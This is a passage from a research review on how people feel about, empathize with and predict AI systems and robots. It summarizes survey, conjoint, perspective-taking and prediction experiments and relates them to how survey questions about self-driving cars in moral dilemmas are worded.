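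Moral concern for machines was more common than belief in their sentience. In the supplementary wave, 60.7% agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong, and 55.7% agreed that they deserve respect. When Anthis and colleagues asked a separate sample about *sentient* robots or AIs, 71.1% agreed that they deserve respect. So people care whether a machine can suffer, but many object to cruelty even towards machines they don't believe can suffer. They may dislike what the cruelty shows about the torturer, or the word "torture" may make them imagine a victim.

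Many people were also afraid of AI. Between 2021 and 2023, the share who thought robots or AIs might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, and by 2023 about three-quarters thought AI might harm future generations. A respondent asked to imagine being the car may therefore start out suspicious of it.

### Which features raise moral concern

It is hard to tell from ratings of real products which features matter, because a robot puppy differs from a chess program in many ways at once. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, separated the features with a *conjoint experiment*, in which researchers vary several features at random and ask people to choose between the descriptions. The 1,163 US participants each saw 13 pairs of imaginary AIs and chose which AI in each pair would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions covered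 seven of 11 features. Most features had three levels, such as expressing emotions "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent".

All 11 features affected people's choices. Acting on moral judgements had the largest effect. Participants were 23.7 percentage points more likely to choose an AI that did this to a great extent than one that did not do it at all. The same comparison gave differences of 22.1 points for expressing emotions, 18.4 for recognizing emotions and 17.6 for cooperating with humans. A human-like body added 15.9 points compared with no body. Trying to avoid damage, using human language and acting autonomously each added between 10 and 13 points, and having a complex program added 9.1. Greater intelligence added 8.4 points, but that figure compares "to a great extent" with "somewhat", because every AI had some intelligence. Participants were also less likely to choose AIs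 that worked for a business, provided entertainment or served as experimental subjects than AIs designed for companionship.

The weak effect of complexity suggests that people don't feel much moral concern for a machine just because its inner workings are complicated. This doesn't contradict the three-factor theory, because a complex program can still behave predictably, and attributing intentions to a machine is different from thinking it wrong to harm it.

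The strong effect of moral judgement may matter more for moral preference elicitation. If even the neutral wording leads people to think of the car as making moral decisions, they may feel more concern for it before anyone asks them to empathize. The experiment doesn't establish this, though, because its questions were about harming AIs, not the decisions AIs make.

The results are also relative, because participants had to choose one AI from each pair even if they thought it could never be wrong to harm a machine. The effects therefore measure which AIs people put first, but not how much they care about any of them. Ladak and colleagues deliberately described the AIs' behaviour, writing "expresses emotions" rather than "feels emotions", so participants could decide for themselves whether the AIs felt anything.

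*Who Sees Human?* describes stable individual differences in anthropomorphism, which predict how much moral care people show an agent and how much responsibility and trust they place in it. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, surveyed 300 Americans. The strongest predictors of moral consideration for AIs included identifying as a science fiction fan, feeling positive emotions towards AIs and believing that technology can have a spirit or life force. They also included prejudice against AIs for not being biological, which predicted less consideration. An empathy request may therefore have little effect on people who already anthropomorphize machines, and may irritate those who find the idea of empathizing with a machine absurd.

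### Brain responses to a robot's pain

Unlike surveys, brain measurements don't depend on people reporting their reactions accurately. Researchers at Toyohashi University of Technology (2016) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 15 adults as they looked at photographs of a human hand or a robot hand. In some pictures, for instance, a knife cut a finger, and in others the knife lay a short distance away.

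The painful scenes produced a larger response than the harmless ones between 500 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared, whether the hand was human or robotic. Between 350 and 500 milliseconds, the difference was significant for the human hand but not for the robot hand. However, the direct test of whether the effect of pain differed between the two hands fell just short of significance (p = 0.079), so these results don't prove that people respond differently to them. The study had only 15 participants, and a larger one could easily give a different result.

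The university suggested that the early response to the robot may have been weaker because people cannot adopt a robot's perspective, since robots' bodies and minds (if they have minds) are so different from ours. This is a conjecture, as the researchers did not ask participants to take the robot's perspective or measure whether they did. They drew partly on an experiment by Li and Han, in which instructions to take another person's perspective reduced the brain's response at a similar moment. A small response to the robot therefore does not necessarily mean that people failed to take its perspective.

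The larger late response is also ambiguous. It may reflect empathy or alarm at seeing a blade in something shaped like a finger. The robot's hand had the same basic shape as a human hand, and a self-driving car has nothing comparable. Whatever the response means, it is evidence about the participant, who could react strongly to the cut finger without knowing how the robot works or what it would do next.

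### Appearance, descriptions and helpful behaviour

Schömbs and colleagues tested whether making a robot seem more human increases empathy in an ordinary task. They randomly assigned 180 people to four versions of an online puzzle, in which a video of a robot showed them each move. Half worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot, and half with Panda, an industrial arm. Within each group, half read a technical description of the robot, and the rest read that the robot was "Charlie", who liked helping people and had enjoyed playing board games with his robot friends.

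Afterwards, participants filled in an empathy questionnaire with a scale from 0 to 4. Those who worked with Pepper averaged 2.05, against 1.87 for Panda. Those who read the story about Charlie averaged 2.06, against 1.86 for those who read the technical description. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.086 and p = 0.071). The experiment was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed smaller ones. The story may also have failed to make the robot seem more human, since participants who read it did not rate the robot's character and abilities as significantly more human than the others did.

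The questionnaire itself included a mild request to empathize with the robot, which every participant received. Schömbs and colleagues worded the items hypothetically to nudge people to imagine themselves in the robot's position. One item asked participants whether they would enjoy making the robot feel better, and another asked whether they would want to help if it were upset.

Before the questionnaire, the researchers also let participants sign a petition for the robot, write in its guestbook or simply move on. Of the 180 participants, 86 signed the petition and 25 wrote in the guestbook, with no significant differences between the groups. Schömbs and colleagues classed both signing and writing as empathic. But the petition asked for a new sensor for the robot, which someone might support just because they want a machine to work properly. Participants in every group saw the robot more as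 a tool than a team member.

Building a robot does not reliably change people's reported empathy either. In *IKEA effect and empathy for robots*, Tsumura and Yamada (2025) had participants assemble a simple Lego robot, alone or with someone else, to see whether people empathize more with a robot they have built. The researchers concluded that assembly promoted empathy, but participants' empathy did not change significantly from before the task to after it, so that conclusion is hard to accept without further evidence.

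### What deliberate harm does to a robot's perceived mind

Harming a robot appears to have a more consistent effect, though a small one. Psychologists call the tendency to see more mind in something after someone deliberately hurts it the "harm-made mind". One explanation is that people understand a moral wrong as involving both a wrongdoer and a victim, so when they read about a cruel act with no obvious victim, they assume the target can suffer.

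Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, repeated earlier work on this effect in two experiments, with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about a Dr Richardson who regularly either oiled the circuits of a robot called George or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel. Half read that George could detect and show emotions, and half that it could not. They then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that George could feel pain.

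Participants who read about the stabbing gave higher ratings in both experiments. In the second, the average rose from 2.14 to 2.73 when George showed emotions, and from 1.34 to 1.57 when it did not. All these averages are well below the midpoint of 4, and most people still disagreed that George could feel pain, but those who read about the stabbing disagreed less strongly. The ratings depended much more on whether the robot showed emotions than on whether anyone harmed it.

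However, the harm did not increase how much mind people attributed to George overall. Participants who thought George could feel more pain also credited it with more mind in general, which should have raised the average. But among participants who gave George the same rating for pain, those who had read about the stabbing credited it with less mind, and the two tendencies cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that some people may deny the robot a mind to make the cruelty seem less serious, or may react to the harm at first and then remind themselves that George is a machine. The researchers did not test these explanations.

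George is the victim in these stories, whereas the car in the brake-failure case would be cast as the wrongdoer. People might therefore attribute more intention to the car rather than more pain, which could make them more willing to blame it. Most people expect empathy to have nearly the opposite effect.

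## Experiments that instruct people to take a machine's perspective

In many experiments, people who take another person's perspective come to think better of that person's group. A few researchers have tested whether the same happens with machines. They ask some participants to empathize with a machine, give others different instructions or none, and then compare the groups' attitudes towards the machine, such as concern, liking or anxiety. They don't measure opinions about what the machine should decide.

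### An emulated brain in a factory

The most informative of these tests is a 2023 experiment by Ladak and colleagues, who recruited 273 people in the United States. All participants first read about a future in which engineers scan human brains and run the scans as software, creating workers called emulations. They then read an article about one emulation, which worked in a factory under unpleasant conditions, suffered psychologically and finally faced shutdown because it was obsolete.

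Ladak and colleagues randomly gave participants one of three sets of instructions before the article, reusing the wording of a companion experiment about a farmed pig. In the pig experiment, one group was told to imagine how the pig felt about its situation and "try to feel the full impact of what the pig has been through". Another was told to avoid getting caught up in the pig's feelings and "remain objective and detached". The third group received the neutral wording, with no extra instructions.

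After reading, participants said how far they had focused on the emulation's feelings. They also rated six emotions, including compassion and tenderness, which the researchers averaged into a score for empathic concern. To measure *self-other overlap*, or how close they felt to the emulation, they chose one of seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Finally, they said how much moral concern they should show to emulations in general. The averages were as follows:

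| Measure | Took its perspective | No instructions | Stayed objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on its feelings (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.40 | 2.71 |
| Empathic concern (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Self-other overlap (1 to 7) | 3.13 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
| Moral concern for emulations (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.04 |

Participants seem to have tried to follow the instructions, since all three groups differed significantly in how much they focused on the emulation's feelings. But moral concern was almost the same in every group (p = .908). The instructions also had no significant effect on answers to a questionnaire about prejudice against artificial beings in general.

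The experiment could easily have failed to detect a small effect of the empathy request on moral concern. With about 90 people in each group, the true difference between the perspective-taking and neutral groups could be roughly half a point in either direction, so a large effect is unlikely.

The ratings also show only that people tried to imagine the emulation's feelings, not that they imagined them accurately. Someone who pictured the factory vividly but was wrong about the emulation's feelings could still give herself five out of five.

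### Why the neutral group matters

Ladak and colleagues found a gap of 0.52 points in empathic concern between participants told to take the emulation's perspective and those told to stay objective. Only 0.21 points of that gap separate the perspective-taking group from a neutral group given no instructions, while the other 0.31 separate the neutral group from the objective group. Without the neutral group, the whole gap could have been attributed to the request for empathy.

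McAuliffe and colleagues found a more lopsided pattern in their meta-analysis of experiments with human victims. The table below compares their results with those of the two experiments by Ladak and colleagues. It gives differences in empathic concern in standard deviations. For the pig and the emulation, these figures are the gap between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within them.

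| Target | Imagine-other against no instructions | No instructions against staying objective | Imagine-other against staying objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in distress | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Farmed pig | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Emulation | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

(The first two figures for people don't add up to the third because they come from different sets of experiments.)

Researchers have mostly made the least useful of these comparisons, between imagine-other instructions and instructions to stay objective. McAuliffe and colleagues found 107 such results, but only 18 that compared imagine-other instructions with no instructions. Of the 107, 90 were statistically significant, more than one would expect from experiments of their size, so researchers or journals have probably left some non-significant results unpublished. Only three results compared imagine-self instructions with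 no instructions, and the differences were 0.06, 0.08 and −0.21. None suggests that imagining oneself in a victim's place adds much to the concern people feel anyway.

Ladak and colleagues expected that asking participants to empathize would have a larger effect for pigs and emulations than for humans. Most readers already sympathize with a distressed human, so the request changes little, but sympathy for a more distant target has more room to increase. The pig results fit this idea reasonably well. The emulation results fit it less well, and a difference of 0.14 could be due to chance with groups of this size.

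The researchers tentatively suggest that asking people to empathize has the most effect when the target is moderately distant from them. People empathize with those close to them without being asked, they can empathize with a pig if they try, and an emulation may be so remote that trying makes little difference. Consistent with this, the instructions raised participants' focus on the pig's feelings by 0.73 points over the neutral group, and on the emulation's by 0.40. But the pig and the emulation differ in many ways besides distance, and two targets are too few to show that the effect peaks at a middle distance.

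### How the mediation analysis works

Ladak and colleagues also asked why moral concern stayed flat when empathic concern did not. Earlier psychologists had proposed two ways in which perspective taking could improve attitudes to a group. It might make people feel compassion for one member, which then spreads to the rest, or it might make that member seem more like oneself. The researchers tested both with a *mediation analysis*, a method that divides an effect into the parts that pass through intermediate steps and the part that doesn't. Comparing perspective taking with staying objective, the analysis goes like this:

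1. Estimate how much the instructions changed moral concern altogether. This is the *total effect*, and it was −0.03, or practically nothing.
2. Estimate how much the instructions changed each intermediate step, called a *mediator*. Here the mediators were empathic concern and self-other overlap, and perspective taking raised both.
3. Estimate how strongly each mediator goes with moral concern among people who received the same instructions and had the same score on the other mediator.
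4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 for each mediator. These products are the *indirect effects*: +0.07 through empathic concern and +0.05 through self-other overlap.
5. Estimate the difference in moral concern between the groups when both mediators are held equal. This is the *direct effect*, and it was −0.14.

The total effect is the sum of the indirect and direct effects, apart from rounding. All figures are standardized, so they show relative sizes rather than points on the seven-point scale. The indirect effects are small, and their 95% confidence intervals only just exclude zero (0.01 to 0.14 for empathic concern and 0.003 to 0.09 for self-other overlap).

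Compared with staying objective, perspective taking appeared to have two opposite effects. It raised moral concern by making people feel compassion and closeness, and it lowered moral concern in some other way. Ladak and colleagues suggest that detachment may have its own benefit, because participants who stayed objective may have thought more carefully about their values and concluded that it doesn't matter what a mind is made of. The pig experiment gave a similar result for two of its three outcomes.

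The analysis gives this idea weak support. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not compassion, so step 2 shows cause and effect, while step 3 shows only that people who felt more compassion also expressed more moral concern. Some participants may have cared about artificial beings from the start, which would make them score high on both.

The same problem affects the direct effect. Suppose two participants both rate their compassion at five out of seven, but one was told to feel the full impact of the emulation's suffering and the other was told to stay detached. The second is probably the more compassionate person, because she reached five despite her instructions. She would likely express more moral concern whatever her instructions. Comparing people with equal compassion ratings can therefore make objectivity look beneficial even if it does nothing.

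The direct effect isn't separate evidence either, because the direct and indirect effects must add up to a total near zero. Overestimating the indirect effects therefore makes the estimated direct effect more negative by the same amount.

Ladak and colleagues advise caution in treating these paths as causal. They repeated the analysis with controls for age, education, politics, personal distress and several other characteristics. The path through empathic concern to moral concern for emulations remained significant, but the path through self-other overlap did not. None of the controls measured how much participants cared about artificial beings before they read the article.

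Few surveys would tell people to be detached, so the comparison with the neutral group is more relevant to deciding how to word the brake-failure question. In that comparison, neither the indirect effects (0.03 and 0.01) nor the direct effect (−0.07) were statistically significant.

### How an emulation differs from a self-driving car

The emulation is a copy of a human mind, which makes its perspective unusually easy to imagine for a machine's, and Nagel's worry about alien experience hardly applies to it. A reader who asks how she would feel on that factory floor may come close to how the emulation feels, if it feels anything. She doesn't have this advantage with a car whose behaviour comes from a trained network, so empathizing with the emulation would not show that people can empathize with the car.

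Participants also found the story hard to believe, rating its believability 2.51 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.32 for the story about the pig. This did not surprise Ladak and colleagues, because the scenario was so futuristic. Disbelief may have weakened the effect of the instructions, and a scenario about a self-driving car, which people can see on the road, might produce a stronger effect.

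The most important difference is that the emulation is a moral patient and makes no decisions. Participants judged how much concern it deserved, which may not predict their judgements about what a car should do. After imagining the scene through the car's cameras, a respondent might change her answer about what it should do without feeling any more concern for it, or she might pity the car and still want it to swerve.

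### Writing a day in a robot's life

Other experiments have been about real robots. In *Diversity Training With Robots*, Wullenkord and Eyssel (2022) borrowed a method psychologists had used to reduce prejudice against elderly people. They showed 55 people in Germany a picture of NAO, a small humanoid robot, and had them write a story about its everyday life. Eighteen had to put themselves in the robot's place, 20 had to avoid stereotypes about robots, and 17 received no further guidance. Before and after writing, participants answered questions about their attitudes to robots.

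The results hardly justify the claim in the paper's subtitle that perspective taking "backfires". On a seven-point scale of anxiety about robots, the perspective-taking group averaged 3.53 and the group without guidance 3.63. The group avoiding stereotypes averaged 2.71, which was significantly lower than the group without guidance, but the difference from the perspective-taking group was not significant (p = .08).

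The evidence for a backfire comes from changes in anxiety over time. Anxiety rose slightly among people who took the robot's perspective and fell in the other two groups, but the difference between these changes was not statistically significant (p = .055, or .084 after adjusting for characteristics such as gender and experience with robots). Taking the robot's perspective did not significantly change how much mind people attributed to it. The experiment was also very small. Wullenkord and Eyssel calculate that it had at most a 34% chance of detecting a small to medium effect.

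Fifty of the 55 stories described the robot only at work, 22 gave it emotions, and 16 gave it a name such as Robby or Bob. In one, the robot complains that its owner Tobias lost interest within minutes and put it back in a dark corner. People who had to put themselves in the robot's place were not significantly more likely than the others to write about its emotions. Writing about a robot's day seems to be enough to make some people invent an inner life for it, even without a request to empathize. The life they invent resembles that of a neglected servant or pet, and the stories are little help in understanding how NAO's software works.

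Ikeda (2024), in *Exploratory Investigation of the Effects of Perspective Taking and Awareness of Vulnerability*, ran a larger version online with 360 people in Japan. All of them saw a picture of the robot NAO, learned that it could talk and do simple chores, and had five and a half minutes to describe its day. Ikeda assigned them to four groups. One group was told to write as if they were the robot. Another was reminded that the robot was fragile and could not be restored after severe damage. The third received both the instruction and the reminder, and the fourth received neither.

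The four groups did not differ significantly in anxiety about robots, in how much they attributed a mind to robots, or in how familiar the robot seemed. Anxiety averaged 3.45 on a five-point scale in the perspective-taking group and 3.37 in the group with neither instruction. Mind attribution averaged 3.55 and 3.46 out of 7, and familiarity 4.37 and 4.25. Because the groups averaged 90 people each, this is much better evidence than the German experiment that a perspective-taking instruction has little effect on attitudes to robots in either direction.

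The wording "as if they were the robot" is also close to "if you were the car", and closer than anything in the emulation experiment, but the robot's day contained no moral choice. Ikeda analysed participants' vocabulary to check that they had followed the instructions, and found that the words for "master" and "human" were typical of those who wrote as the robot. He concedes that this check isn't robust. If its result is right, participants changed how they wrote about the robot but not what they thought of it.

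In both experiments, even the people without special instructions had to imagine the robot's day. The experiments therefore compare only imagining a robot's life from outside with imagining it from inside. Someone answering "What should the car do?" might not think about the machine's life at all, and the experiments can't show how that differs from either kind of imagining.

### Seeing through a robot's eyes

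In *Embodiment into a robot increases its acceptability*, Ventre-Dominey, Gibert and colleagues (2019) used a headset to show participants live three-dimensional video from a robot's eyes, rather than asking them in writing to imagine its perspective. The robot faced a mirror, so participants who looked ahead saw its face where their own should have been. In one condition, the robot's head copied their head movements in real time. In the others, it stayed still or made movements that didn't match theirs. The researchers used two robots, a humanoid called iCub and a cartoonish one called Reeti, and ran two experiments with about 16 people each.

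When the movements matched, participants felt that they controlled the robot. They also liked it more and felt closer to it than when it stayed still or moved independently. Which robot they saw made no difference. This looks like the clearest success of perspective taking with a machine, but the choice of comparison matters here too. Liking fell significantly below its starting level after a session with a motionless robot (p = .012) and after one with mismatched movements (p = .044), while the evidence that matched movements raised it above that level is weaker. Part of the gap may therefore show only that people dislike wearing a headset when the robot doesn't move with them.

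A follow-up, *Insights on embodiment induced by visuo-tactile stimulation during robotic telepresence* (Farizon, Dominey and Ventre-Dominey, 2021), kept the headset and the mirror but replaced movement with touch. An experimenter stroked the participant's face with a paintbrush while another brush stroked the same place on the robot's face, either in sync or out of sync. When the strokes were in sync, the 24 participants felt more strongly that the robot's face was theirs and that they were located where the robot was. However, they did not like the robot more or feel closer to it.

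Farizon and colleagues conclude that feeling embodied in a robot is not enough to change how people feel about it. Their comparison of the two studies also suggests different explanations for the liking and closeness results. Liking was unusually low after mismatched movements, which fits the suspicion that participants were annoyed. Closeness was unusually high after matched movements, so controlling the robot may really have made people feel closer to it. The follow-up was also small, and it gives only weak evidence that there was no effect.

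Neither study gave people the perspective of a machine that acts on its own. When the movements matched, the robot's head copied the participant's, so the participant was controlling it. A headset could similarly show a respondent the crossing through the car's cameras. She would then know what the cameras record, but not how the software classifies the five people or why it steers as it does.

### The viewpoint of someone who repairs a robot

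Researchers can also vary whose viewpoint people take without asking them to take the machine's. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) had 129 people in Japan read about a relative's humanlike housework robot that had broken down. In half the versions, "you" dealt with the robot, and in the other half the relative did while "you" watched. Whoever dealt with it either repaired it or just moved it to the next room. Participants then rated how capable the robot was of pleasure and other mental states, and whether it had moral rights.

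Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it (p = .004), attributed more moral rights to it (p = .039), and were more reluctant to throw it away. Among participants who imagined watching the relative, the repair had no significant effect on these ratings. Tanibe and colleagues explain this by arguing that a good deed needs a beneficiary, so people who imagine helping something see more feeling in it. Similarly, readers see slightly more capacity for pain in a robot that someone stabs.

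The result needs replication, since the test of whether viewpoint changed the effect of helping on moral rights was only marginal (p = .071). The single word "you" changed how much feeling people saw in a robot, though nobody had to imagine the robot's experience. "What would you do if you were the car?" also contains that word. If the result holds, the question could shift people's answers by casting them as the one who acts, without making them empathize with the car. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need another group that answers as a human driver.

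### Chatbots and decision systems

Most people do not currently deal with emulations or humanoid robots. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether telling people to take the perspective of a chatbot or a decision system affects their judgements, though several experiments come close.

In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants labelled 20 images together with a chatbot and then talked with it about why it had performed badly. Afterwards they reported their empathy for it and willingness to help it. The study did not instruct participants to take the chatbot's perspective.

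*Alter egos alter engagement* describes a chatbot study in which some participants were instructed to take the perspective of another human, not the machine. They thought of a person they knew who might benefit from discussing their mental health, and talked to the chatbot as that person. The other participants spoke as themselves.

An earlier experiment on welfare decisions also varied viewpoint, as do experiments on the people in a car crash. In *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), 987 US participants imagined that either they or someone else in their city was applying for a social benefit. In 36 rounds, they said whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI program to handle the application, given how much faster the program was and how many more valid claims it would reject. Unlike the robot experiments, this one asked for a judgement about a machine's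 decisions, but participants took the viewpoint of people affected by those decisions rather than the machine's.

HAC Lab's *VPT* describes a George Mason University project on whether virtual reality can increase people's empathy for robots and their readiness to take a robot's visual perspective. Data collection runs through autumn 2026. Visual perspective taking means working out what someone or something else can see, so for a car it would cover the view from the cameras but not the choice of whom to hit.

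*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) probably comes closest to asking people to take a decision system's perspective. Participants read that a lender had received complaints about discrimination. Either "you" or an employee called Jo had reviewed the loan applications, together with an AI system or a human colleague, and participants divided the responsibility between the two team members. Both versions used a human viewpoint. A third could present the same complaints from the AI system's position and ask the same question about responsibility. Researchers would have to specify whether that position meant the data the system received or what it was like to be the system. Participants could follow the first instruction by reading the loan files, but nobody knows how they could follow the second.

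## Tests of whether people understand machines well enough to predict them

Someone who understands another's point of view should be better at predicting what the other will think or do. Researchers can check those predictions, but not a participant's feeling that she has imagined a robot's day correctly. Accurate predictions don't prove that someone has taken the other's perspective, because they can also come from general beliefs or past records. But if people who try to take the other's perspective predict no better than people who don't, trying probably taught them little.

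### How people predict one another

*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people start from their own view and adjust it step by step towards the other person's. A man who finds a joke funny first assumes that his wife will find it just as funny, then lowers that estimate as he recalls her taste, and stops at the first estimate that seems plausible. He usually stops too early, so his prediction stays too close to his own reaction, a bias called *egocentric anchoring*. In the experiments, the bias grew under time pressure and shrank when the researchers rewarded accuracy. People hurrying through an online survey about self-driving cars have little time and no reward for accuracy.

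*Changing Places* (Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2013) proposes a *dual judgment model* of how people predict someone else's reaction to an emotional situation. People first predict how they themselves would react, then adjust for the ways they think the other person differs from them. The first prediction is often wrong because of *empathy gaps*, in which people who are calm underestimate how much fear, hunger or pain would change what they want and do. This error carries over into their predictions about other people, however well they adjust for differences.

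People make the first judgement even about situations they could never be in. Van Boven and colleagues had 139 students read about either Tom, who had testicular cancer, or Sheila, whose son nearly died during childbirth. The students rated how much they had mentally changed places with that person, from −3 (not at all) to +3 (a great deal). Women averaged +1.27 for Tom, and men averaged +0.98 for Sheila. About half the students listed a similar experience of their own, such as serious flu or anger at a professor over a grade.

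Respondents might therefore be quite willing to imagine being a car, but draw on experiences that have little to do with being one. The second judgement would then be the harder one. A man thinking about Sheila knows a good deal about how her situation differs from his own, whereas a respondent thinking about the car can leave out her own fear but doesn't know what else to leave out or what to put in its place.

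### Taking a perspective and asking for one

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether telling people to take another person's perspective makes them more accurate. When the researchers described the tests to 336 people, about 68% predicted that perspective takers would do better than people without instructions.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They tried to identify emotions from faces, eyes or postures, tell fake smiles from genuine ones, or spot lies. Perspective takers reported trying harder to adopt the other person's viewpoint, but they were 0.26 standard deviations less accurate than the uninstructed group. This drop was not consistent across experiments, and in one test of fake smiles perspective takers were significantly more accurate. In the next nine experiments, most participants predicted the tastes or opinions of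 a partner or a stranger. Perspective takers were slightly less accurate on one of three measures and no different on the other two.

The last experiment, with 104 couples, added a group who could question their partners. One member of each couple predicted how the other would respond to 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. The perspective takers first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Other participants spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The table shows how many responses participants predicted exactly and how many they thought they had.

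| Group | Correct predictions | Predictions they thought were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Took the partner's perspective | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 6.4 and 7.4 (two groups) | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking helped only with the statements the couple had discussed. Participants were about equally confident in every group, so they had little idea how well their method had worked. Ikeda used a very similar writing exercise with the robot NAO, as did Wullenkord and Eyssel. If the exercise doesn't help people predict a spouse of ten years, they are unlikely to learn much about a robot from it.

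Eyal and colleagues point out that becoming less egocentric can make people less accurate about someone like themselves, because their own opinion was a good guide. But relying less on one's own viewpoint should help when the other's is known to differ. Machines often differ from people, so an instruction that reduced projection might improve predictions about them. However, asking "What would you do if you were the car?" could just as easily increase projection. No experiment appears to have compared the two wordings by how well people then predict a machine.

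### Predicting a classifier with and without explanations

Computer scientists call a model *simulatable* if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In *forward simulation*, the person sees a new input and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, she sees an input and the model's output, and predicts what the model will do when the input changes.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran both tests with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted the network's outputs before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour that a separate program generated. The researchers included equal numbers of cases the network got right and wrong,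 so students could not succeed just by working out the true answer.

Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Of five explanation methods, one raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Another, which showed the students a similar known case, raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. No other improvement was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out moderate benefits.

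The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. An explanation can therefore seem helpful without helping people predict what the system will do, and the same may be true of imagining the system's point of view.

### What people infer from a language model's answers

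Those networks did one narrow task each. Someone using a language model has to guess how it will handle many kinds of question after seeing it handle a few. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured these guesses as follows:

1. A participant estimates how likely a language model is to answer a certain question correctly.
2. She sees how the model answered a different question.
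3. She revises her estimate for the first question, or leaves it alone.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements, covering 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. When they did, a small language model called BERT could partly predict the changes from the text of the questions. For example, BERT predicted that people would expect a model that fails an easy question to fail a hard one too.

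These inferences make sense for people but can fail for machines. Participants who saw a model correctly answer a question about Hume's theory of morality became more confident that it could tell which of two actions was clearly wrong. Llama-2, a model made by Meta, answered the Hume question correctly but got the question about the two actions wrong. A respondent who hears that a car's software can state the rules of the road might overestimate how well it applies them.

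Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well their performance matched people's expectations. The score for one question is *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*), where *b* is the estimated probability that the model will answer correctly, and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones both raise the score, and a larger α increases the penalty for misplaced confidence. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight when α was 1 but lowest when α was 99, a value that suits someone who will rely on a model only when at least 99% sure it will answer correctly.

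This reversal suggests that a more capable model can mislead people more when mistakes are serious, but the evidence is weak. At the higher setting, all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392, and the values of *b* came from using BERT to imitate the participants. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) supports the general idea with people's own estimates. Its participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

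People also struggle to judge whether an answer in front of them is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed participants a language model's answers with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned internally to each answer, which participants couldn't see.

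People overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers use the term *calibration gap* for the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model does. People were also worse than the models at separating right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78% of the time, compared with about 59 to 60% for people's estimates and 50% for chance. Most participants lacked expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely largely on how the explanation sounded.

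### Predicting what a model will choose

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) comes closer to the brake-failure case than tests that use questions with a correct answer, because its participants predicted choices that depend on preferences. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions about money, such as how many tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice an AI chatbot would make on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, but participants did not know this. The table gives the averages for four of the decisions. In the last one, a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

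| Decision | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance to triple them, out of 100 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Tokens bet on a 50% chance of 2.5 times the stake, out of 200 | 91.8 | 96.8 | 123.1 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57.3% | 51.2% | 10.1% |

In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. A simple theory of AI would not have made the predictions accurate. For example, someone who thought of the chatbot as kind would have been right about the gifts but badly wrong about the prisoner's dilemma.

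Individual participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. When the gift could be up to 100 tokens, participants predicted that the AI would give about 0.35 tokens more for each extra token they gave themselves. By this estimate, someone who gave nothing would predict a gift of about 22 tokens, and someone who gave 50 would predict about 40. Everyone was predicting the same number, so their own generosity gave them no information about it. The pattern also appeared in a gift decision that participants had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers.

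This looks like egocentric anchoring, and it occurred without any request to empathize. When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict other participants' choices, they projected about as strongly but predicted considerably more accurately. Anchoring on oneself causes smaller errors when the target is similar to oneself. People who had used AI more often did not predict it better, and those who spent longer on their predictions did not project significantly less.

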